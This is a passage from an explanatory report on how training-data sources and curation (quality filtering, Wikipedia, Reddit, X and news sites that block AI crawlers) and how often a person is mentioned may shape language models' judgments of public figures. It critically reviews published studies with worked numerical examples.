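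Finally, the institute decided how much of each kind of page to use. It sorted the pages into 24 topics with 20 quality levels each, trained many tiny models on different mixtures, and estimated which mixture would give the best benchmark results. The chosen mixture contained a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does, so a physicist probably gains exposure relative to a senator or a film star. Within each topic, the best pages could appear up to seven times and the worst not at all. In one example from *Olmo 3*, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times.

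An invented politician with 1,000 mentions shows what this can do to coverage. For simplicity, pages between the two extremes appear once.

| Quality of page | Mentions on the web | Average sentiment | Copies used | Mentions in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | +0.2 | 7 | 700 |
| Middle | 500 | −0.2 | 1 | 500 |
| Bottom | 400 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The average sentiment is −0.28 on the web and +0.03 in the corpus, although nobody has written anything new about the politician and exposure has risen only from 1,000 to 1,200. The example assumes that the low-quality pages are also the hostile ones. If the classifier scored long critical investigations highly and fan pages poorly, the average would fall instead. *Olmo 3* notes that the benefit of repeating documents falls off rapidly after a handful of copies, so seven copies of one page probably also teach a model less than seven different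 pages would.

### Wikipedia

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) is the most detailed measurement of how a major source treats named people. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published it. Rozado compiled 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly from existing lists. The terms included the names of American presidents since Jimmy Carter, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists, Western prime ministers, British members of parliament, news organizations and think tanks. Many people had two terms each, such as "Bernie Sanders" and "Senator Sanders".

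Rozado found 3.8 million paragraphs in an October 2022 copy of the English Wikipedia that contained these terms or a few others included as a check. For each term, GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, labeled the sentiment toward the term in up to 200 randomly chosen paragraphs. Positive, neutral and negative labels counted as 1, 0 and −1. The check terms scored as expected, with Nelson Mandela positive and Joseph Goebbels negative.

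Right-of-center Americans had lower averages than left-of-center ones in every group of people Rozado tested: presidents, senators, representatives, governors, justices and journalists. The same was true of Western prime ministers and American news organizations. Paragraphs about people and institutions on the right also conveyed more anger and disgust, and less joy, than those about the left. Rozado calls the overall tendency mild to moderate. American think tanks showed no difference, and the difference for British members of parliament was negligible.

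In a second test, Rozado looked for the same pattern in an OpenAI product. The test used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. Rozado trained embeddings on all of Wikipedia and measured how close each political name was to 1,756 words from a standard list of positive and negative terms. Names from the left were typically closer to the positive words, and names from the right to the negative ones. The associations in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had a mild to moderate correlation with those in the Wikipedia embeddings.

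Rozado thinks the most likely explanation is that Wikipedia influenced OpenAI's models, since it is implausible that the models influenced Wikipedia text from 2022, but concedes that something else could have influenced both. Newspapers and books are obvious candidates, because Wikipedia's editors rely on them. If OpenAI also trained on them, the correlation could exist even if its training data contained no Wikipedia articles. OpenAI offers the embedding model as a separate tool for uses such as search, so the model's associations are not the opinions that ChatGPT expresses.

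The tilt within Wikipedia also has several possible explanations. One is that the Republicans on the list had been in more scandals than the Democrats, in which case an impartial encyclopedia would have more negative paragraphs about them. Rozado considers a related possibility, that conservatives speak more negatively and Wikipedia reports what they say. He replies that the instructions were to rate only sentiment toward the target, but that doesn't address negative sentiment based on what the target did.

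The tilt may also come from GPT-3.5, which labeled the text. If it had the same leaning as the models in the name-swapping study, its labels would show a tilt even if the encyclopedia were even-handed. Replacing each name with a placeholder before labeling would have reduced this problem. The embedding test partly answers the objection because it didn't use a language model to label text. But embeddings reflect any words that occur near a name, so bad news about a person can look like criticism of them.

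The British result is inconclusive. If GPT-3.5 marked down every conservative, Conservative members of parliament should have scored lower as well. But the model may have learned very little about most of them, in which case it would have no bias to add to their scores. Rozado also suggests that British politics is less polarized, and that some members share a name with people outside politics, so paragraphs about those people would have made the averages less accurate.

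A tilt in Wikipedia would matter less for people who have more text about them elsewhere. Suppose Wikipedia's average sentiment toward two politicians is 0.3 lower than that of the rest of the corpus. If one has 100,000 mentions, 1,000 of them in Wikipedia, then Wikipedia lowers the average by 0.003. If the other has 60 mentions, 40 of them in Wikipedia, then Wikipedia lowers the average by 0.2. Wikipedia's direct influence should therefore be greatest for people like minor officials and retired scientists, whom Rozado's best-known results don't cover.

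Wikipedia's indirect influence is harder to estimate. Other websites paraphrase Wikipedia, and deduplication does not detect paraphrases. Olmo 3 also has a second training stage of 100 billion tokens, in which 3.0% of the text is questions and answers that another model wrote from Wikipedia passages. That is about 70 times Wikipedia's share in the first stage.

Earlier research found that Wikipedia's political slant had been shrinking. *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (Kellogg Insight, 2012) describes a study in which Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu searched about 70,000 articles on American politics for 1,000 phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other, such as "estate taxes" and "illegal immigration". Articles created in Wikipedia's first years used the Democrats' phrases more, while those created after 2005 showed little of this slant. Wikipedia became more neutral mostly because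 newer articles, some with the opposite slant, came to outnumber the old ones. Revision of the old articles contributed only slightly.

This is compatible with Rozado's finding, because he measured something else ten years later. An article can use neutral vocabulary for taxes and still describe a senator harshly. The finding about revision may matter for articles about people, because the article on a politician who was already prominent in 2002 may still have some of its original slant.

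None of these studies compared how models trained with and without Wikipedia judge the same politicians. Rozado also notes that base models show no strong political leaning on standard tests, while post-trained models do. This makes it less likely that chatbots get their leanings directly from Wikipedia. But those tests mostly cover issues, so base models may still have learned opinions about people that the tests don't detect.

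### Reddit

To train GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. OpenAI used the score as a readily available sign that somebody had found the page worth reading.

*Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) compared a public recreation of that collection with Wikipedia and a crawl of British websites. The Reddit-based collection was markedly skewed toward current news from the United States. American politicians and other people in the news would therefore have been mentioned more often in it than in a broader sample of the web.

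Votes may also have skewed how favorably the chosen pages described people, because users upvote articles they agree with. A forum whose members detest a senator will upvote hostile articles about that senator and downvote friendly ones. *Know thy corpus!* found a skew in subject matter, but it measured topics and genres, not sentiment.

Google and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 for access to Reddit's posts, and in 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, accusing it of training on posts without such an agreement. Surveys by the Pew Research Center show that young American adults use Reddit far more than older ones, and that men use it more than women. So a singer whose admirers are mostly over 60 probably has fewer fans writing there than an equally popular video game maker.

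Reddit supplies 5.9% of the text in Olmo 3's second stage of training, but this text contains few opinions about celebrities. The Allen Institute took posts and comments from academic forums and had GPT-4o mini turn them into multiple-choice questions. Another developer's "Reddit data" could be very different, such as raw threads about politics or films.

### X

X, formerly Twitter, has even more commentary about individuals, and Elon Musk's xAI has had privileged access to it since buying X in March 2025. That June, X changed its rules for outside developers to forbid them from training foundation models on its posts. Other companies still get the posts that journalists found newsworthy enough to quote, often from people who were already famous.

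In the best-known measurement of a tilt toward one person on X, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic compared prominent accounts in 2024 and found that views and reposts of Musk's posts jumped in mid-July, well beyond the increase for the others. Views add no text to xAI's training data themselves, but they could lead to more replies that mention Musk and so increase how often he appears in it. Those replies could be admiring or abusive. No experiment has connected this jump to Grok's judgment of Musk, which later training and live search may also affect.

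### News sites

News organizations probably write more about living public figures than any other kind of publisher, and many now tell AI companies not to crawl their sites. By the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?* Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots*, reported that 79% of nearly 100 of the biggest British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler, compared with 58% (61 of 106) in February 2024.

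Blocking is also common outside the very top sites. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3% of the sites it tracks block Common Crawl, the source of most of Dolma 3.

The largest outlets don't divide neatly by politics in whether they block AI crawlers. The New York Times, the BBC and HuffPost blocked every AI crawler in Tobitt's data, but so did the Daily Mail, The Telegraph and the New York Post. Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report allowed them all, as did The Independent and Politico.

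Larger samples show a clearer pattern. For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets in September 2025. Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates the press, had classified these outlets by political leaning. The researchers also sorted about 15,200 websites of all kinds by audience, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter.

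| Group | Share blocking OpenAI's training crawler |
|---|---|
| News outlets rated neutral | 58.0% |
| News outlets rated left-leaning | 19.6% |
| News outlets rated right-leaning | 4.1% |
| Websites with a politically balanced audience | 18.5% |
| Websites shared mostly by Democrats | 7.3% |
| Websites shared mostly by Republicans | 7.0% |

By both measures, sites in the political center block the crawler much more often than partisan ones. Outlets rated left-leaning were nearly five times as likely to block it as those rated right-leaning, but sites with Democratic and Republican audiences blocked it at nearly the same rate. These results may differ partly because the audience measure covers charities, shops and campaign pages as well as news.

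*New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), a press release from the political consultancy PSG Consulting and the associated advocacy group Innovating for the Public Good, reports that of 153 American outlets, center-left ones were the strictest and far-right ones were among the most open. The sample is small and its sponsors are calling for regulation, but the pattern is in the same direction as the press ratings.

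A news site's reliability makes at least as much difference as its politics to whether it blocks AI crawlers. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to compare 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that regularly publish false or misleading claims. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully excluded at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

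Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, but some sites configure their servers to block crawlers. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused the request. For that crawler, the gap between reputable and misinformation sites in what a company could collect may be smaller than their robots.txt files suggest.

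If neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets had published equal amounts of text, and every crawler had obeyed their blocks, the blocking rates in the table would give a new corpus with 19% of its news from neutral outlets, 37% from the left and 44% from the right. The change in real corpora has been much smaller. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English pages from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from websites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. They don't attribute the rise to blocking. Elsewhere in the paper they report much larger increases between different periods, so the direction of the shift is consistent but its size is uncertain.

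In the same analysis, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti searched FineWeb for pairs of words that occurred in the same sentence much more often on partisan sites than on balanced ones. On right-wing sites, the leading pairs included "President" with "Trump", "President" with "Biden" and "Donald" with "Trump". On left-wing sites, they were mostly about causes and groups, such as "climate" with "change" and "union" with "workers". More text from right-wing sites would therefore probably increase mentions of both Trump and Biden in the training data. Counting pairs doesn't show how favorable the sentences were, but right-wing sites presumably treat the two men very differently.

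Blocked articles can still reach a model by other routes. OpenAI has paid News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, and Axel Springer, which owns Bild, for their content. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found several newspapers that allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking those of its competitors. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent* counted 30 commercial relationships with AI or AI search companies among 70 large publishers. Developers can therefore have quite different coverage of the same politician depending on which publishers they pay.

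Publishers are also blocking indirect access to their pages. Lozo (2026) reported in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* that 23 news organizations were among 241 sites preventing the Internet Archive from saving their pages, to stop AI companies from training on the copies.

The studies by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti and by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured which sites block crawlers and, in one case, how a corpus changed. Neither study tested a model, so any resulting change in how favorably models judge politicians is an inference.

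Any such effect should be weakest for people who have long been famous. A new robots.txt rule doesn't remove pages that Common Crawl has already stored, and more than 20% of the text gathered before 2024 for FineWeb's educational subset came from sites that now bar Common Crawl from those pages. The older snapshots may contain a decade of coverage from such sites about a senator who took office in 2012, but they have no comparable backlog for a mayor elected in 2025. A new model's training text about that mayor therefore has to come from sites that still allow crawlers and from publishers the model's developer has paid.

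## The effect of how often a person is mentioned

Language filters, repeated pages and crawler blocks all change how many times a corpus names a person. That number could affect a model's answers in three ways, each of which requires separate evidence. The model might rate a frequently mentioned person as more famous, pick that person's name more often when a question has several possible answers, or judge the person more favorably.

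### Counting mentions

Reading through trillions of tokens again for every name would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a faster method. It relies on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. For the six-word corpus "Cook met Bush and Cook left", the list looks like this:

| Row | Starts at word | Text from there on |
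|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and Cook left |
| 2 | 3 | Bush and Cook left |
| 3 | 5 | Cook left |
| 4 | 1 | Cook met Bush and Cook left |
| 5 | 6 | left |
| 6 | 2 | met Bush and Cook left |

The two mentions of "Cook" are next to each other in the list, so to count a name, the software only has to find the first and last rows that begin with it. It checks the middle row, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the row it wants, and repeats. Finding each row takes about 43 steps for a corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues indexed a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however common the name is. The index can also find documents that contain several phrases at once, such as a name and the word "fraud", but it takes up several times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed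 version, but searching it takes seconds.

An index counts strings of text, but people can have several names and share names with others. Mozafari and colleagues took each person's aliases from Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia, and had GPT-4.1 discard the ambiguous ones. "Donald" would be ambiguous, for example, because on its own it more likely means Donald Duck than Donald Trump, according to *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how computers build databases of facts. The software also counts a mention only once when one name contains another, as "Barack Obama" contains "Obama".

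Full names can be ambiguous too. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) describes a collection of sets of about three people or things that share a name. Mozafari and colleagues describe their check only for aliases, so an obscure surveyor named James Brown could be credited with the singer's mentions as well as his own. Such an error barely changes a celebrity's count, but it can move someone with ten real mentions from the bottom of a ranking to the top.

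Researchers who lack access to a model's training data often use Wikipedia page views to estimate how often it mentions a person. Page views measure readers' curiosity, which can jump when someone dies or goes on trial. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared page views with the probability that each of 22 models assigned to a name presented without a question. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two lists and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.85 for the largest. Abdallah and colleagues warn that someone who is prominent mainly in non-English text or in a specialist field may have few page views and still be familiar to a model.

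### Frequency and judged fame

Mozafari and colleagues avoided this substitution by studying two Olmo models whose entire training corpus, 7.4 trillion tokens by their count, is public. They drew 5,000 random entries from Wikidata for each of five types: people, places, organizations, works of art and products. Comparing every pair would have required about 750 million prompts, so they kept only the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned entries of each type, 2,000 in all.

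The smaller model has 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the larger has 32 billion. The researchers asked each model to score an entry's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and averaged three answers. They also asked which of two entries was more popular, took the majority of three answers, and turned the choices into a ranking with a formula closely related to the Elo system. The table gives the Spearman correlations between these results and exposure for entries about people.

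| Ranking compared with exposure | All 400 people | 200 most mentioned | 200 least mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, pairwise | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Larger model, scores | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Smaller model, pairwise | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Smaller model, scores | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.00 |

The figures for all 400 people are high mainly because of how the researchers chose the sample. Imagine a model that can tell the 200 most mentioned people from the 200 least mentioned, but orders the people within each group at random. Its correlation would still be 0.75, because three quarters of the variation in rank among 400 people lies between the two halves. When a ranking separates the groups perfectly, the overall figure is

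overall correlation = 0.75 + (correlation in the upper group + correlation in the lower group) / 8

For the larger model's pairwise ranking, this formula gives 0.75 + (0.60 + 0.14)/8, or 0.84, which matches the published figure. It also reproduces the 0.82 for page views. Most of the published figure therefore reflects the model's ability to tell celebrities from people almost nobody writes about. The sample omits the other 4,600 people, whose levels of fame would have been harder to tell apart.

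The result for the most mentioned people is better evidence. Among them, the larger model's ordering correlates moderately (0.60) with how often the corpus names each person. Its direct scores correlate much less (0.13), possibly because the model gave most of these people nearly the same high score, leaving small random differences to decide their order.

Among the least mentioned people, the pairwise correlation is 0.14. This is weak evidence of a relationship, because two unrelated rankings of 200 people would have a correlation at least that far from zero about 5% of the time. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that judgments still align with exposure for rare entries, but their stronger evidence comes from products, for which the same model's correlation was 0.48. For obscure people, a few more or fewer mentions seem to make little difference to how famous the model judges them to be,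 though misattributed mentions could have hidden a relationship.

They also conclude that the models' judgments align more closely with exposure than with Wikipedia popularity. Their main table can't establish this because it contains only correlations with exposure. The larger model's ranking of people is about as close to the exposure ranking as page views are. They would also need the correlation between the model's ranking and page views. Given the other two correlations, it could be anywhere from about 0.37 to almost 1, so the model's ranking might be closer to page views than to exposure.

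The researchers did not change the corpus to test whether the judgments would change. Winning an Oscar makes an actor more famous, which brings both more mentions and more page views. A model might also learn that the actor is famous from a single sentence about the award, without the other 50,000 mentions. Still, the claim that exposure is correlated with judged fame among well-known people is plausible and fairly well supported.

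### Frequency and choices

A model can also favor a famous name in a question that isn't about fame. In one example from Abdallah and colleagues, the right answer was Marie de' Medici, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the better-known Marguerite of Valois. To measure how often this happens, they built PopMCQ, a benchmark of 12,210 factual questions from four existing collections. The answers include places and works as well as people. GPT-4o generated 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers used page views to select which ones to show.

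Every question has several versions with the same right answer and different wrong ones. In the baseline version, the three wrong options are chosen at random. In the hardest version, they are the three most famous candidates, all more famous than the right answer. In a reverse version, all three are less famous than the right answer.

For each model, Abdallah and colleagues calculated the correlation between answering correctly and the fame of the chosen option. On MuSiQue, a set of 874 questions that each require combining several facts, the correlation averaged −0.23 across 22 models in the baseline version and −0.86 in the hardest one. The second figure is much less striking than it appears, because the right answer in the hardest version is always the least famous option, which would make the correlation strongly negative even for a model indifferent to fame. If the right answers were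 also less famous than the wrong options in other questions, a model that guessed at random would have a correlation of about −0.75. The finding that 99.8% of the errors in one test were choices of a more famous option also means little, because every wrong option was more famous.

Accuracy is more informative because the design doesn't force it to change. These are the results on MuSiQue:

| Model | Random wrong options | All wrong options more famous | Change in points |
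|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 70.1% | 64.5% | −5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | −6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | +4.3 |

The three strongest models lost about 6 points each, which is more than chance would usually produce with 874 questions. The four smaller models lost almost nothing or improved. Abdallah and colleagues explain the gains by noting that some very famous wrong answers have little to do with the question and are easy to rule out. If so, fame and relevance changed together in this experiment, so the accuracy figures do not isolate the effect of fame.

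The larger models' results are also inconsistent. In the hardest version, the researchers reported that Claude chose one of the two most famous options 50.5% of the time and the right answer 58.7% of the time. The right answer is never one of those two options, so the rates can't add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 109%. The totals for Gemini and o1-mini also exceed 100%. Either some of the numbers are wrong or the researchers measured something other than what they describe. The losses of about 6 points therefore need confirmation, preferably with newer models.

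To test whether the errors came from ignorance, the researchers first asked five small models the questions without any options. They then gave each model the hardest version of the questions it had answered correctly, and accuracy was only 52%. Without a score for the same questions with random wrong options, we can't tell how much of the failure is due to fame and how much to the multiple-choice format. Across the 22 models, about 29% of the errors in the hardest version were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse version. But on MuSiQue, Llama 3 8B's overall accuracy was almost identical in the two versions (45.5% and 44.9%), so it must have got about as many questions right only in the hardest version as only in the reverse version.

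A further version offers one very famous wrong answer, two obscure ones and "None of the above", which is correct. Models chose "None of the above" 11% of the time and the famous name 34% of the time. That leaves 55% for the two obscure names, or about 27% each. Fame therefore gave an option an advantage of roughly 7 points over an obscure one when both were wrong. Part of that advantage may come from plausibility, since GPT-4o rated the more famous wrong answers slightly more plausible on average. (The paper also proposes a correction for the models' choices, called PopDebias.)

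The benchmark uses page views, so it doesn't show that mentions in training text cause any of this. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested the cause directly by continuing to train existing models on text about 50 pairs of invented people. The people in each pair shared four facts and differed in a fifth. The text repeated one shared fact more often for one person and a different shared fact more often for the other. The researchers then measured how far each fact moved the model's preference between the two.

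The models' preference shifted toward the person whom the text had linked to the fact more often, and the shift grew with the imbalance. From the smallest imbalance to the largest, the average effect, in units of log-probability, rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3, but only from about zero to 0.06 in Llama 3.2. Each shared fact fitted both people equally well, so better evidence for one of them cannot explain the result.

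In the account that Tong and colleagues propose, two quantities multiply. Simplified to a choice between two people, A and B, it is

odds of choosing A over B = (how common A is / how common B is) × (how strongly the question suggests A / how strongly it suggests B)

If the corpus mentions A ten times as often as B, and the question's wording suggests B five times as strongly as A, the odds are 10/5, or two to one, in favor of A, even though B fits the question better. In an example from Tong and colleagues, a question describes a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. The answer is Rod Stewart, but the model chose Eric Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the training text tied the record label more strongly to Clapton.

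Guessing the more common name is reasonable when a question gives little information, because most sentences about musicians are about well-known ones. It becomes a mistake when the question contains enough information to rule that person out. The experiment also suggests that total mentions may matter less than how often the corpus mentions someone in the relevant role. A model asked for a leading economist might name one with 50,000 mentions, nearly all about economics, over one with a million mentions as a television host.

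These results also matter for interpreting a model's opinions. A model that lists a frequently mentioned writer among the three best living novelists would not necessarily rate that writer's work above the work of those it left out.

### Frequency and approval

People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly (the mere-exposure effect), which is the main reason to suspect that frequent mentions might also raise a language model's approval of a person. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four models for a similar effect. Each model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds, and one post appeared in every feed. The model then rated that post's statement and three new ones for truth, importance, sentiment or interest. Repetition raised all four ratings in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised truth ratings slightly and lowered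 some of the others. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change, but its responses became mildly skeptical of repeated content.

So even this small group of models showed no common mere-exposure effect. The repetition was also in the prompt, where a model can detect it and react to it, perhaps by treating the repeated post as spam. A model cannot look back through its training text to detect that a senator's name appeared two million times.

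Christian and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of training text. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". They checked whether common English words scored higher, then adjusted for how positive or negative the words are, because positive words tend to be more common.

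| Question | Models that favored common words | After adjusting for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Most of the reward models scored common words higher even as answers to the "worst" question. If frequency made a model rate a word's meaning as better, common words should have scored lower there. After the adjustment, the preference for common words was most widespread for this question. The models therefore seem to favor common words as answers to any question, rather than rate the things they name as better. Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from the base models on which developers built the reward models. The same tendency could put a notorious politician on a model's lists of both the best and the worst leaders.

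Early evidence of a link between how often a name is mentioned and approval came from ordinary first names. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 American names in four language models. They put each name into the sentence "This person's name is" and, much as Rozado did with politicians' names, measured whether the model's representation of the name was closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. For names held mostly by non-white Americans, they correlated this pleasantness score with the name's frequency in the training corpus or an approximation of that corpus. They did this twice, with word lists of different lengths.

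| Model | 25-word lists | 8-word lists |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| GPT-2 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| T5 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| XLNet | −0.14 | 0.02 |

The best-known result, the 0.49 for BERT, means that rarer names were closer to unpleasant words. The relationship disappears in BERT with the shorter lists, and there is no sign of it in GPT-2, which of the four models is most like today's chatbots. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) withdrew a separate finding of the study because of a coding error but did not change these figures.

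A later study, *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022), raises a more serious problem for this kind of test. The researchers applied an earlier version of it to 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas, measuring how much closer Black names were to unpleasant words than white names were in each area. The results correlated with other measures of racial prejudice in the same areas. The correlation with a standard test of implicit bias, for example, was 0.23. When the researchers controlled for how common Black names were in each area's tweets, that correlation fell to 0.06, and none of the correlations remained statistically significant.

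Van Loon and colleagues attribute this to word embeddings' tendency to place rare words near each other. Negative words are rarer than positive ones, so a rare name can end up close to "unpleasant" words even if no one has written anything unpleasant about people with that name. They tested simple embeddings, in which a word has the same numbers in every sentence, so the explanation may not fully apply to BERT. Their explanation does show that closeness to unpleasant words is an unreliable measure of disapproval when studying the effect of frequency.

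An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate some factors that go with a name's frequency. Common names are usually one token, while rare ones are often split into several. The researchers put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and recorded, for each name, which words in the wrong answers misled a model. For example, wrong answers containing "violent" misled it in 183 of 5,457 cases when the character was called Nichelle. Race, gender and the number of tokens each made a difference when the other factors were the same, and names grouped only weakly by frequency.

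Their results show that models treat names differently, but not that models treat common names better. First names are also a poor stand-in for public figures. Text containing "Nancy" is about thousands of different women, whereas nearly all text containing "Nancy Pelosi" is about the politician, and much of it expresses an opinion about her.

More mentions could also make a judgment firmer without making it more favorable. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measures how easily a statement in the prompt can change the answers of Pythia models, whose training corpus is public. The prompt's maximum influence fell as the number of times the corpus mentioned a subject together with a particular answer rose. When such mentions were rare, some answers were easy to change and others were not. This fits the toy model, in which each further mention has a smaller effect. A famous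 person's reputation in a model may therefore be hard to change, whether it is good or bad.

Models' judgments of infamous people show that being mentioned often is not enough for approval. The politicians in the name-swapping study were all frequently mentioned, yet Adolf Hitler scored far below Giovanni Falcone. Similarly, Christian and colleagues found that although "Hitler" is common enough to have its own token, one reward model scored it about −9.5 as the greatest thing ever, close to the bottom of a vocabulary that averaged −5.3.

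These cases rule out a large frequency effect but not a small one, because a model might have rated Hitler even lower if the corpus had mentioned him less. Comparing a notorious criminal with an obscure one would not show whether a small effect exists either. The obscure criminal scores better in the toy model, and that gap could hide a modest benefit from being mentioned often.

Comparing people who are all notorious would work better. Suppose that coverage of two dictators is equally hostile, averaging −0.9, but that one has 10,000 mentions and the other a million. With the earlier default of +0.1 and its weight of 100, the toy model gives them scores of −0.89 and −0.90. With a frequency bonus of 0.05 for each tenfold increase in mentions, the scores become −0.69 and −0.60, so the more frequently mentioned dictator scores 0.09 higher.

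Researchers could make this comparison with the Olmo models, since anyone can count names in their corpus and question the models directly. The experiments described here don't include it, so it remains a hypothesis that frequency itself raises a model's approval of a public figure. The hardest part would be finding dictators whose coverage is equally hostile, because some have admirers who write as much as their critics do, and counting names doesn't separate praise from criticism.

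## The effect of how favorably a person is written about

In the toy model, favorable coverage raises a judgment, hostile coverage lowers it, and exposure determines only the size of the change. To test this on real people, researchers need to know the average sentiment toward each person in a corpus too large to read in full. They can estimate it by sampling passages, labeling them with a classifier and checking some of the labels against human ones.

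### Scoring target sentiment in a corpus

A random sample of documents rarely contains enough text about one person. If one document in a million mentions a certain governor, a sample of 300,000 will probably include none of them. Looking the name up in an index of the corpus and drawing mentions at random works better. If 20% of the governor's mentions are favorable (+1), 20% are unfavorable (−1) and the rest are neutral (0), the average of 200 random mentions will usually fall within 0.09 of the average for all mentions, and the average of 2,000 within 0.03. Rozado labeled at most 200 Wikipedia paragraphs per term, which is enough to compare large groups of politicians but often too few to detect a difference between two senators.

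Researchers must also decide how much surrounding text to include, since much of it refers to the person only by a pronoun. *Entity-Level Sentiment* (2024) therefore gives each person or other entity one label for the whole document. In its dataset, almost two thirds of the entities appear by name only once in a text. Most of these are neutral, but ignoring them would leave out nearly half of all the entities described positively or negatively.

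*Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) asks a language model for the speaker's attitude toward each politician, "not about their situations or conditions", so that bad news about a person doesn't count as criticism. Asking the model to explain each rating made the ratings more consistent. The model also did better with speeches in their original language, even Hungarian, than with machine translations. Some sentences are still hard to label. One of the news sentences that Elbouanani and colleagues used calls Angela Merkel "the cork in the bottle" for Europe's populists. The correct label is positive, but a labeler would choose it only after realizing that the writer wants the populists contained.

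Finally, people label a random subset of the passages without seeing the classifier's answers. Accuracy must be measured separately for each person, because the classifier may make more errors about one than another. Suppose two invented senators, Hale and Ortega, have 1,000 mentions each. The classifier recognizes 80% of the favorable passages about each senator and 80% of the unfavorable ones about Hale, but only 50% of the unfavorable ones about Ortega, because her critics tend to be sarcastic. It labels the passages it misses as neutral.

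| | Truly favorable | Truly unfavorable | True average | Labeled favorable | Labeled unfavorable | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | 200 | 200 | 0.00 | 160 | 160 | 0.00 |
| Ortega, if her coverage is like Hale's | 200 | 200 | 0.00 | 160 | 100 | +0.06 |
| Ortega, if her coverage is harsher | 200 | 320 | −0.12 | 160 | 160 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the classifier makes the corpus appear to favor Ortega when it doesn't. In the third, it hides a tilt against her. The name-swapping study suggests that a classifier biased against Hale could produce the same errors even without sarcasm in the text.

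Human labels can correct the count. If the classifier finds half of the unfavorable passages about Ortega, then the 100 it found imply a total of 200. But the estimate of one half has to come from passages about her, and it has a margin of error too. With 50 hand-labeled unfavorable passages, the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 64%, and the corrected count between about 156 and 277. In the second row, her average would then be between +0.04 and −0.08, so the check would not show even whether her coverage was favorable.

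### Negative text in, negative text out

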